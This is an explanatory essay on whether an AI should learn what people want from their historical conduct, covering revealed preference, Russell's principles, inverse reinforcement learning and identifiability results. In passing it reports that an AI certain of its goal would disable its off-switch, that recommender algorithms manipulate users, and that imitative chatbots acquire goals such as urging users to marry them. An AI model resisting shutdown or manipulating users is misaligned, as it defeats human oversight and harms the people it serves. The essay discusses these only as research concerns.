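# Should an AI treat humanity's historical conduct as evidence of what humanity wants?

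## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Value alignment is the project of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reliably act in line with what people want or value. Such a system needs information about what people want, and the largest source is conduct, meaning what people, groups and states have done, as distinct from what they said they wanted. Conduct includes wars, laws, purchases, strikes, massacres and reforms. Economists have inferred preferences from conduct since the 1930s, and AI researchers have adopted much of their method. Philosophers and many economists doubt that the inference is as direct as it looks.

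Suppose a machine has only a complete list of what states did in the twentieth century. The list includes mobilisations, invasions, conscription laws, arms budgets and peace treaties, but no diaries, speeches or opinion polls. It would give the machine little help in working out whether people wanted war. States went to war repeatedly, with enormous losses, when they could apparently have stayed at home. The most obvious explanation is that people wanted war, but the list fits other explanations about as well. People may have wanted land or safety and put up with war to get them. Governments may have attacked because they expected an attack. Or a few men may have decided, and everyone else went because the alternative was prison. Theories of why wars happen allow for all of these explanations.

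### A factual question and a normative one

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The factual question is whether conduct shows what people want. The normative question, which is about what ought to happen, is whether an AI should act on wants it has learned in this way.

A yes to the factual question does not settle the normative one. Suppose letters proved that most people in some country once wholeheartedly wanted a war and understood what it would involve. It would not follow that an AI serving them should have started one, because the people across the border would have objected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the point using the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do or already believe cannot by itself show what ought to be done, because people could be mistaken. Having the AI learn its values from examples doesn't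 solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the examples and decide, for instance, whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths.

In economics, a discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year that it lies in the future. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) puts the rate that American households reveal through their saving at around 5% a year. The Stern report of 2006, an influential review of the economics of climate change, used 0.1%, on the ground that the welfare of future generations should count as much as that of people alive now, less a small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. After a century, a benefit keeps less than 1% of its weight at the 5% rate and about 90% at the 0.1% rate. Stern's argument doesn't depend on how households save, so one can accept the 5% as a fact about conduct and still reject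 it as a basis for climate policy.

Answering no to the factual question also leaves the normative question open. Election officials count a ballot even if the voter ticked the wrong box in confusion, and they have good reasons to. An AI might likewise have reason to respect a choice that reveals very little about what the chooser wanted.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

"Want" has several meanings that need to be separated. A *revealed preference* is one inferred from a person's choice among available options. A *stated preference* is one the person reports, as in a survey or a vote on a question. A *reflective preference* is what the person would want after correcting false beliefs and thinking carefully. A man who volunteers in August 1914, expecting to be home by Christmas, reveals a preference for enlisting over staying on the farm. In a letter to his sister, he may state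 the opposite preference, writing that he would rather have stayed but the whole village was going. His reflective preference, informed by knowledge of the next four years, might differ from both.

People can state preferences about things they will never get to choose. A person may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that her answer can count as one more piece of behaviour, on a par with a purchase, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. It is hard to decide how far to trust the answer when it conflicts with what she does. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects this problem to what psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap, on which the literature goes back to the 1930s. Her behaviour may be as misleading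 about what she wants as an answer given to make herself look good, because people act under constraints or trade one thing they value against another.

The standard definition of reflective preference comes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A person's "ideally considered" preferences are those she would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. There seems to be no easy way to derive these from her actual preferences and circumstances, but the concept is still useful because a person's conduct can reveal conflicting preferences. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. An investment requires giving up 4 units of well-being and returns 6 one period later, and the investor counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Beforehand, both the loss and the return lie in the future, so the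 plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she decides to invest. When the day comes, the loss is immediate, so the plan is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she backs out. She has revealed a preference for investing and a preference against it, and observing more choices of the same kind won't show which one should count.

### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson (1970) recalled in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* that the theory of the consumer was close to empty before the mid-1930s. Economists held that people maximise their satisfaction, but when challenged to explain satisfaction, they defined it as whatever people's behaviour maximised. Samuelson wanted a theory that observation could refute, so in 1938 he proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

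His condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns two baskets of goods. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded B, she must not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. Suppose A holds six loaves and two cheeses, and B holds two loaves and three cheeses. In January a loaf costs 1 coin and a cheese costs 3, so A costs 12 coins and B costs 11. She buys A, which reveals a preference for A because she could have afforded B. By June the price of a cheese has risen to 5 coins, so A costs 16 and B costs 17. If she now buys B, she violates the condition, because she could have afforded A. Suppose instead that in June a loaf costs 2 coins and a cheese costs 1, and she has only 7 coins. She can then buy B, which costs 7 coins, without violating the condition, because A costs 14 and she can't afford it.

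Later economists extended the test to longer chains of choices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases passes a suitable version of the test, the purchases maximise some utility function, which is a numerical ranking of baskets. Most applied work uses this result, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) set out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

This is an achievement, but it shows only that the shopper acts *as if* she were maximising something. Samuelson himself pointed out that a falling apple follows the path that minimises a mathematical quantity, and that nobody thinks the apple deliberates. Orderly behaviour does not show that the chooser wants anything, and this matters when the chooser is a state rather than a shopper.

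Choices that seem inconsistent do not show the absence of a want either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna goes without dessert when the only fruit left is a single apple, because taking the last piece would be rude. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices seem contradictory only if we ignore table manners. Sen (1993) made the general claim in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

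Beliefs also have to come from outside the record of choices. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, observed that the revealed-preference approach assumes choices reveal underlying preferences and does not get rid of those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argued that this assumption fails as it stands because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A later chapter of his, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Romeo, who drinks poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so eloping with her is in fact among his options. Defining preference by choice would therefore wrongly imply that he prefers death to eloping with her.

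A defender of Samuelson can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices, so Romeo's feelings are irrelevant. Hausman answers that economists do not stick to this usage and could not. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prison companies rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing the prisons. To explain the rise, economists have to mention what investors believed about future profits as well as their desire for higher returns. Guala rejects both the view that preferences are mental states and the view that they are patterns of behaviour, but he still describes them as dispositions that depend on belief. The dispute over what preferences are is far from settled, but it gives little support to inferring what people want from their actions alone.

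The gap also appears in everyday decisions such as saving for retirement. American workers often hold their retirement savings in their own employer's shares. Beshears and colleagues report that workers surveyed rate those shares, on average, as *less* risky than a diversified fund, so their choice is poor evidence of a taste for risk. People's choices also depend on how somebody else arranges the options. At four companies that changed the enrolment rule of their savings plans, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined after six months when they had to opt in, compared with between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. The employees hired under the opt-out rule are unlikely to have wanted a pension two or three times as much.

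An AI that has only a list of state acts would struggle to infer what those states wanted. A government that fears invasion and a government that wants its neighbour's coalfields may give the same order to mobilise. To tell them apart, the AI would need to know what each government believed and what else it could have done, and the list includes neither.

### How much a war is evidence of

Conduct can still be useful evidence, but one has to ask how strong it is, and probability theory has an exact way to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes the *likelihood* of a hypothesis as "the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data". An observation supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong that support is.

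Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that before looking at any conduct the machine gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a certain population wants war. If the population does want war, the chance that its state goes to war in a given period is 50%. If it does not, the chance is 30%, since states also fight out of fear or miscalculation, or because their rulers wish it. Then the state goes to war. Picture 1,000 such populations. A hundred want war, and 50 of those get it. Nine hundred do not want war, and 270 of those get it anyway. Of the 320 populations at war, then, 50 wanted it:

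0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.05 / 0.32 ≈ 16%

The war is evidence that people wanted war, but it raises the probability only from 10% to about 16%. The size of the increase depends heavily on the 30% chance of war when people don't want it. If that chance were 3%, the same war would raise the probability to about 65%. If war were equally likely whether or not people wanted it, the probability would stay at 10%.

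Although each war is weak evidence, ten wars would raise the probability to about 95% with the original numbers, provided that the population's wants stayed fixed and each war was an independent draw. But wars grow out of earlier wars, and the same alliances and rulers may lie behind several of them, so ten wars can provide little more information than one or two. A mistake in the 30% would also compound with every war added to the count, so a long record helps only someone who already has a fairly good idea of how often people get wars they do not want.

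### From conduct to an AI

An AI can learn from human conduct in two ways. The first is explicit inference. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer an actor's goal from the actor's behaviour. The designer assumes that people act more or less so as to maximise some reward, and the system searches for a reward that would explain what they did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to revealed preference in economics, and identifies it again in the methods that train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives behaviour a similar role in his three principles for beneficial machines. The second way is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Much of that text describes conduct, including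 histories, news reports, court judgments, memoirs and novels. In pretraining, nobody writes down an assumption about how wants produce acts. The model also learns about the acts through people's accounts of them, which include the writers' boasts, excuses and condemnations. This is true even of a vintage language model, whose training text all predates some chosen year. A language model therefore has much of the information that the machine with the bare list lacked, but that information comes from writers with their own interests.

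However the information arrives, the designer must decide what to align the system with. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets and finds a problem with each.

| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
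| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | People choose what harms them, and some want to harm others |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A rational, well-informed person can still have cruel ends |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Theft may be in her interest, but she is not entitled to steal |
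| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about values, and someone must choose whose to use |

Conduct bears directly on only one of these, revealed preferences. To infer informed preferences, a designer has to correct the record of what people did, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. He also takes from Sen a reason to think the correction may need to be large. People with few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation and want less, so what they settled for reflects their circumstances as well as their wishes. Gabriel himself favors values, or more exactly principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair.

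Researchers do not always distinguish among the six. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

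## The case for learning what people want from what they do

One argument for learning from conduct is that people have trouble saying what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out had it occurred to her. Her earlier bookings might have prevented the mistake. If she had paid extra three times to avoid a night in an airport, the agent could have inferred that she would probably do so again, even though she hadn't said so.

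Conduct is also harder to fake than speech. Anyone can tell a pollster that family comes first, but few people would sell their house to pay for a sister's operation just to make an impression. What someone gives up to get something sets a rough minimum on how much she wanted it, provided she knew what she would lose and could have refused. Conduct is abundant too, because everybody acts, including people no pollster has ever questioned, and a fair part of what people have done has left traces in ledgers, archives, buildings and books.

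### Russell's three principles

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that AI should be redesigned because people have difficulty stating what they want. In what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This fails when the objective leaves something out, as it nearly always does outside the laboratory. Social media companies, for example, designed their recommendation algorithms to get clicks. Russell argues that such algorithms learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably.

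His alternative rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior". He uses "preferences" broadly, to mean whatever each person would want their life to be like. The third principle is a claim about evidence, while the first answers the normative question by stipulation, since it requires the machine to act on whatever preferences it finds.

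A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let a person switch it off. Her reaching for the switch is useful information, since she has presumably seen the machine doing something wrong. If the machine were certain that its goal was to fetch coffee, it would have a reason to disable the switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Russell and his colleagues have turned this idea into a mathematical model called an assistance game, played by a person who knows what she wants and a machine that doesn't know but whose score depends on her getting it. The machine starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises these probabilities as she acts, and she may act partly to teach it.

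### Deeds and the reactions to them

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) gave a reason to be hopeful about the supply of evidence. He said machines will eventually read everything people have written, and most of it is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". This answers much of the worry about the machine with only a list of invasions and treaties, because that list contained no reactions.

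A chronicle of the sack of a town may also include the survivors' petition to the king, a sermon condemning the soldiers, and a letter in which their captain explains that nobody had paid them for months. The sack, the petition, the sermon and the letter are all things people did, so they are all evidence of what those people wanted. From them, an AI could learn that some people gained from the sack and others hated it. The captain's letter also suggests that he expected his readers to disapprove and felt he needed an excuse. The AI would have no reason to conclude that people of that century liked to see towns sacked.

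People's reactions are good evidence of what they wanted, but they do not show that people should have had it. Neighbours have been furious about thefts, but also about heretics, mixed marriages and families they disapproved of moving into the street. Russell also conceded, when asked after the talk, that books are heavily biased because they mostly describe kings, princes and elites.

### The reply to "people behave badly"

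Russell expected his audience to object that they behave badly and would not want a robot to behave like them. He answered that the robot tries to understand why people act as they do, then helps them with that motive or helps them resist it, rather than copying their behavior. For example, a passport official may take bribes because he needs to feed his family and send his children to school. A robot that understood this would help him send the children to school rather than start taking bribes itself.

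Russell gave a different kind of example from the board game Go. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, made a move that lost him a game against a computer. A machine that assumed he played perfectly would conclude that he wanted to lose. To infer what Lee wanted from his move, the machine needs a model of human thinking that includes its limits, and Russell admitted that this would be very complicated.

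The reply works well for these two cases, because the official has a decent aim and a bad way of pursuing it, and Lee simply made a mistake. It helps less with someone who wants another person to suffer, because even a perfect understanding of his motive would only confirm that he wants this. Russell answers that the machine has to respect everybody's preferences, including the victim's wish not to suffer. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell saying more firmly that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life always outweighs that belief. That rule is reasonable, but nobody could derive it from conduct alone, since people have often acted on such beliefs. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad are more pessimistic about preferences in general. They think humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences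 could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

The reply that the machine does not copy people also applies only to machines that infer people's aims in order to serve them, as in an assistance game. It is doubtful for pretraining. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that large language models are different because developers train them to imitate human behaviour. A system that imitates creatures with goals is likely to acquire similar goals and pursue them on its own account. For example, chatbots have tried to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal aim for a person but very odd for a machine.

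### Reading wants from the state of the world

People write mostly about what goes wrong. Hardly anyone records that a vase stood in a hallway for ten years and nobody knocked it over, so satisfied wants may leave little trace in books. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such wants in the world itself in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of a room when a robot first enters it is evidence of what the occupants like, even if the robot has never seen them do anything.

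Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs only one snapshot. The designer describes the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. A candidate goal gives each feature a weight for how much the occupant, Alice, likes or dislikes it. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates how Alice would tend to behave. It assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, and nearly always takes the best action when the others are much worse. Such an assumption about how wants, beliefs and errors together produce behaviour is called a choice model.

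The algorithm then considers every sequence of steps by which Alice could have brought the room from an earlier state to its present one. It computes the probability of each sequence under the candidate goal and adds them up:

P(present state | goal) = the sum of P(past | goal) over every past that ends in the present state

The algorithm starts from a guess and changes the weights little by little in whatever direction increases this sum, while a prior assumption discourages extreme values. At each adjustment, a possible past counts for more if it is more probable given the present state. The algorithm ends up with a goal that makes the present state of the room a likely result of Alice's actions.

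Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Alice can cross a room by three equally short routes: straight through a vase, around it over a carpet, or around it over bare floor. She has crossed twice and the vase is intact. There are nine possible pasts, and in four of them she went around the vase both times. If she doesn't care about vases, all nine are equally likely, so the chance of finding the vase intact is 4/9, or about 44%. If she dislikes breaking vases and takes each safe route 49% of the time, the chance is 4 × 0.49², or about 96%. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she cares about vases. It doesn't show whether she likes walking on carpet, because the room would look the same whichever safe route she preferred.

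More crossings make the evidence much stronger. After ten, there are 59,049 possible pasts, and the vase is unbroken in only 1,024 of them. It would survive less than 2% of the time if Alice were indifferent to it, and about 82% of the time if she were careful.

The robot adds the goal it has inferred to the goal in its instructions. In the version that Shah and colleagues tested, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase, and the robot still goes around it. They compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. The first follows only the instructions, the second also penalizes any change to the room's features, and the third instead penalizes making situations harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

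| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost possibilities | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A fragile toy train moves round the room | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples need picking, but nobody says so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the instructions cover this | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
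| The train needs a battery, and the instructions omit this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The vase is far from any route Alice would take | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The apple test shows that the method can identify what to do as well as what to avoid. The robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples in baskets, and picked more.

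In the battery test, the robot acted correctly even though the algorithm was partly wrong about what Alice wanted. One of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries around, because either preference would have led to nearly the same room. In the last test, Alice had never been near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. Oddly, the robot did better when it was not told where Alice had started, because it then had to consider pasts in which she could have broken the vase but didn't.

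All this depends on generous assumptions, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The robot knows exactly how its world works, including that broken vases stay broken. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish what people had done from what would have happened anyway, and might think someone had put fallen leaves on a lawn as decoration. The designers chose the features by hand, and the worlds were small enough for the algorithm to go through every possible state. Alice is the only person, and she has one unchanging goal and acts more or less rationally over a known number of steps. If the robot assumes too few steps, it learns little. If it assumes too many, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what she wants done, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps can't have cared much about apples.

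The method also works only for things that people have brought about. The algorithm would not detect that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they did not put it there and some of what they do works against it. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for a household robot but could matter a good deal for more capable systems.

### Hospitals and minefields

Now suppose the snapshot shows a whole country, with hospitals in its towns and landmines along its border. Neither could have got there by accident. If the robot applied the method unchanged and treated one Alice as responsible for everything, it would have to find a single goal that makes both likely. If that goal had one feature for hospital beds and another for buried landmines, the simplest answer would be that Alice likes both. The robot would leave the landmines in place and, if it reasoned as it did about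 the apples, might lay more.

Better features would help. If the designer included injuries to people, the hospitals would suggest that Alice dislikes injuries, and the mines would suggest that she doesn't mind them or wants them. Finer features could separate injuries to her own side from injuries to the enemy, but the designer would already need to know a good deal about war to draw that distinction.

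The robot's conclusions also depend on how far back its simulated past begins. If it begins before the war, somebody in it must have laid the mines. If it begins afterwards, the mines were already there, and the robot has to explain only why nobody removed them. Clearing mines is slow, expensive and dangerous, so leaving them in place is weak evidence that anyone likes them. A robot that underestimated the difficulty would badly overestimate how much people like the mines. A robot that knew how mines and hospitals work would treat a minefield mainly as evidence of what some army wanted when it laid it, because a mine can stay dangerous for decades without attention. It would treat a working hospital as evidence of what people want now, because a hospital stops working within days if the staff stay at home.

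Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the world as the product of many people who have different tasks but share some background wants, such as not breaking vases. This improves on assuming a single Alice, but the robot may still draw the wrong conclusion here. Both armies in a war may build hospitals and lay mines, so the mines could look like a shared want too. Each army wanted to stop the other from crossing, and would have been glad to have no mines facing its own troops. The snapshot doesn't contain that information, though a soldier's letter might.

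### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people choose or from what they write. In early 2026 they recruited American adults online and analysed the results for 267 of them. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Afterwards they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the person's earlier choices and another copy the instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. Participants could win money based on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

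The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, because some lotteries are better on almost any view, so the past choices added nine points and the instructions six. On average, two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices were not easy ones.

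The difficulty seems to lie in how people write the instructions. When Claude wrote them from a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them scored 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones and referred much more often to expected value. So written instructions can convey nearly all the information in the choices, but most people don't write instructions that do.

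The results differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Much of this variation depended on how far someone departed from the standard economic theory of risk. Many people prefer, say, a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with the chances cut to a quarter, so under the theory the preference should not flip. Participants who showed none of four possible reversals of this kind were about equally predictable from choices and from instructions. Among those who showed all four, the advantage of choices was about six percentage points larger. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but struggle to describe. The advantage of choices was smaller among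 participants who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The researchers asked each participant to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is statistically no better than chance. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4.

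This is good evidence that choices can reveal what people fail to say, though the advantage is modest. The test also favoured choices, because it scored both agents by how well they predicted further choices. If a participant's instructions described how she would like to choose, and she then gave in to temptation, her tempted choice would still be scored as the correct answer. Ellis and Huang note that it may be unclear what the person truly prefers in such cases. The participants also saw all the options, odds and payoffs and chose only for themselves, which is true of few choices in the historical record.

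### Does "behaviour" mean anything in particular?

Defenders of learning from conduct tend to answer objections by counting more things as conduct. If deeds mislead, the machine can also look at protests, speeches, votes, survey answers and expressions of regret, since people do these too. In the forum post *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a reader of Russell's book *Human Compatible* complains that Russell adds so many qualifications that the word "ultimate" in his principle about behaviour becomes "so watered down as to lose its authority". The reader argues that if law and ethics also shape what the machine learns, observed preferences are only one source among many. Russell uses a weaker wording in a set of slides, where behaviour merely "provides evidence of preferences".

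A stronger form of the complaint is that if answering a survey is behaviour, the contrast between revealed and stated preference disappears. Some advantages of relying on conduct disappear too, since survey answers are easy to fake and cover only what people can put into words. The principle then seems to mean only that we learn about people from what they say and do.

The best reply comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of behaviour, including speech, as a choice from a set of options that may never have been spelled out. To interpret an act, the machine needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. It then assumes that she was more likely to choose an option the better its result was for her:

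P(choice | wants) is proportional to exp(β × value of the result)

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she never errs.

This gives the principle some content, because it means the machine should not take words at face value. Suppose someone tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still forever has obeyed, but the person could have told it to stand still, and the fact that they didn't is evidence that they want it to do something. The machine should not take praise and blame at face value either. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so a scolding can mean "worse than usual" rather than "bad".

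The same reasoning applies to protest. Suppose marching against a war is worth 2 units to someone who opposes it and nothing to anyone else, before subtracting for trouble or danger. Staying at home is worth zero, and β is 1. Where marching is safe and the trouble subtracts only 1 unit, the formula gives opponents a 73% chance of marching and everyone else a 27% chance. A person who stays at home is then fairly likely to be content with the war. Where the police shoot at marchers and the danger subtracts 6 units, opponents march about 1.8% of the time and others about 0.25%. Staying at home is then almost no evidence of a person's view, because nearly everyone does it. Marching is stronger evidence than before, because opponents are about seven times as likely as others to march, compared with less than three times where marching is safe. By this formula, a machine would be wrong to treat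 staying at home as consent in both countries.

Russell's principle also rules out installing values directly. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes, Russell says that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake he wants designers to avoid. A company that installs its own list of values breaks the principle, however broadly one defines behaviour. So does a designer who installs a moral theory because it is true, whatever anyone does or says about it.

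So the principle has content, but what a machine infers from it depends heavily on the options, the expected results and β, which the machine cannot simply observe. The options are plain when a person picks one of two films on a screen, but when a conscript reports for duty, someone has to decide whether the alternative was a quiet life at home, prison or a firing squad. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine that gets an unstated set of options wrong may draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

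## What must be assumed to get from conduct to wants

The standard formula linking conduct to wants, which Jeon and colleagues use, makes the probability of an act proportional to exp(βU), where U is the act's value to the person and β is her reliability. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains that economists and AI researchers separately arrived at very similar formulas.

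A machine that sees only conduct cannot work out U and β separately. Take a general who, in similar situations, attacks 70% of the time and waits the other 30%. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives:

β × (value of attacking − value of waiting) = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

The data fix this product and nothing else, so very different generals fit them equally well.

| β | Value of attacking minus value of waiting | What the general is like |
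|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | He prefers attacking and often errs |
| 2 | 0.42 | He prefers attacking half as strongly and errs less readily |
| −1 | −0.85 | He prefers waiting and tends to pick what he values less |

Watching him for another ten thousand battles would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but no evidence for one row of the table over another. The data rule out only β = 0, because at that value he would attack half the time.

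Confusing β = 1 with β = 2 is a fairly mild error, because the machine still identifies which option he prefers and misjudges only how strongly he prefers it. That matters if it has to weigh his wants against his soldiers'. Getting the sign wrong is much worse, because a machine that tried to help him would do the opposite of what he wants. A negative β is absurd as a description of a whole person, but people do sometimes act reliably against their own wishes, as when a general reads his map upside down and marches away from the town he is trying to reach.

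We can estimate how much more the general values attacking than waiting if we assume that he prefers two coins to one, and that he chooses what he prefers as reliably in battle as he does with coins. Suppose he takes the two coins 90% of the time. Measured in coins, β is then ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2, and attacking is worth about 0.39 of a coin more to him than waiting. The second assumption is doubtful, and we can't check it from his conduct.

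### Any want fits any conduct

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts: a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. A machine must infer both parts from her behaviour alone. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

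A short proof shows that any desire can be made to fit a person's conduct. We can assume, for example, that a general wants his own army to starve, and define a planner that ignores whatever desire it is given and always produces exactly what he does. This pair fits his conduct perfectly, and so would the same planner paired with any other desire.

Nobody's mind works that way, but the machine could not learn this from behaviour and would have to start with it as an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the machine has been given what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the machine then does, the person could have a want that fits all of the machine's information and by which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

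### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle is called Occam's razor. To make it exact, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three explanations that are very short and clearly wrong:

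- The person wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment she wants to avoid what she is doing, and she is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of these three adds only a line or two of code to that description, so each is close to the minimum length.

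A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer because it has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people who had been thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers offered different prices for goods depending on those digits. A full explanation would have to include this bias and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A machine that favoured short programs would therefore tend to reject the sensible explanation. Even if it found that explanation, it could put a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner that turns them into actions. The two signs would cancel, so the program would predict the same behaviour and be hardly any longer, but it would attribute to the person the reverse of everything she really wants.

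Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they present this as a conjecture and don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The argument from the two minus signs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't distinguish a want from its opposite.

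The second explanation in the list is the dangerous one for anyone learning from history, because it sounds realistic. An AI that relied on it would infer that people wanted every famine their governments caused and every war they lost.

### What people assume about each other

People work out each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that failing to reach a goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. Few people would dispute this, and it already rules out many bad readings of history.

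People share only some of their assumptions about how conduct relates to wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a machine took its assumptions from one group of people, it would use them to interpret everyone else's conduct.

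Another reply is to ask people what they want. If a man smokes every day and says he regrets it, his regret is a reason to count the smoking as an error. The forum post *Normative assumptions* considers extending this from regret to everything people say, but notes that people lie, mislead and hold biased opinions about themselves. Speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too: somebody who wanted to suffer could have a planner that made him complain about suffering. The AI therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. At least when people have no audience to impress, this is much safer than assuming that their actions mostly reflect what they want.

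### Modelling particular mistakes

A designer can also build specific human failings into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models false beliefs and temptation. Its simulated people may be wrong about the world, and may value a reward d days away at only 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where a higher k means more impatience. Someone who discounts rewards this way makes plans and abandons them when the time comes to act, like the investor in the model of Beshears and colleagues.

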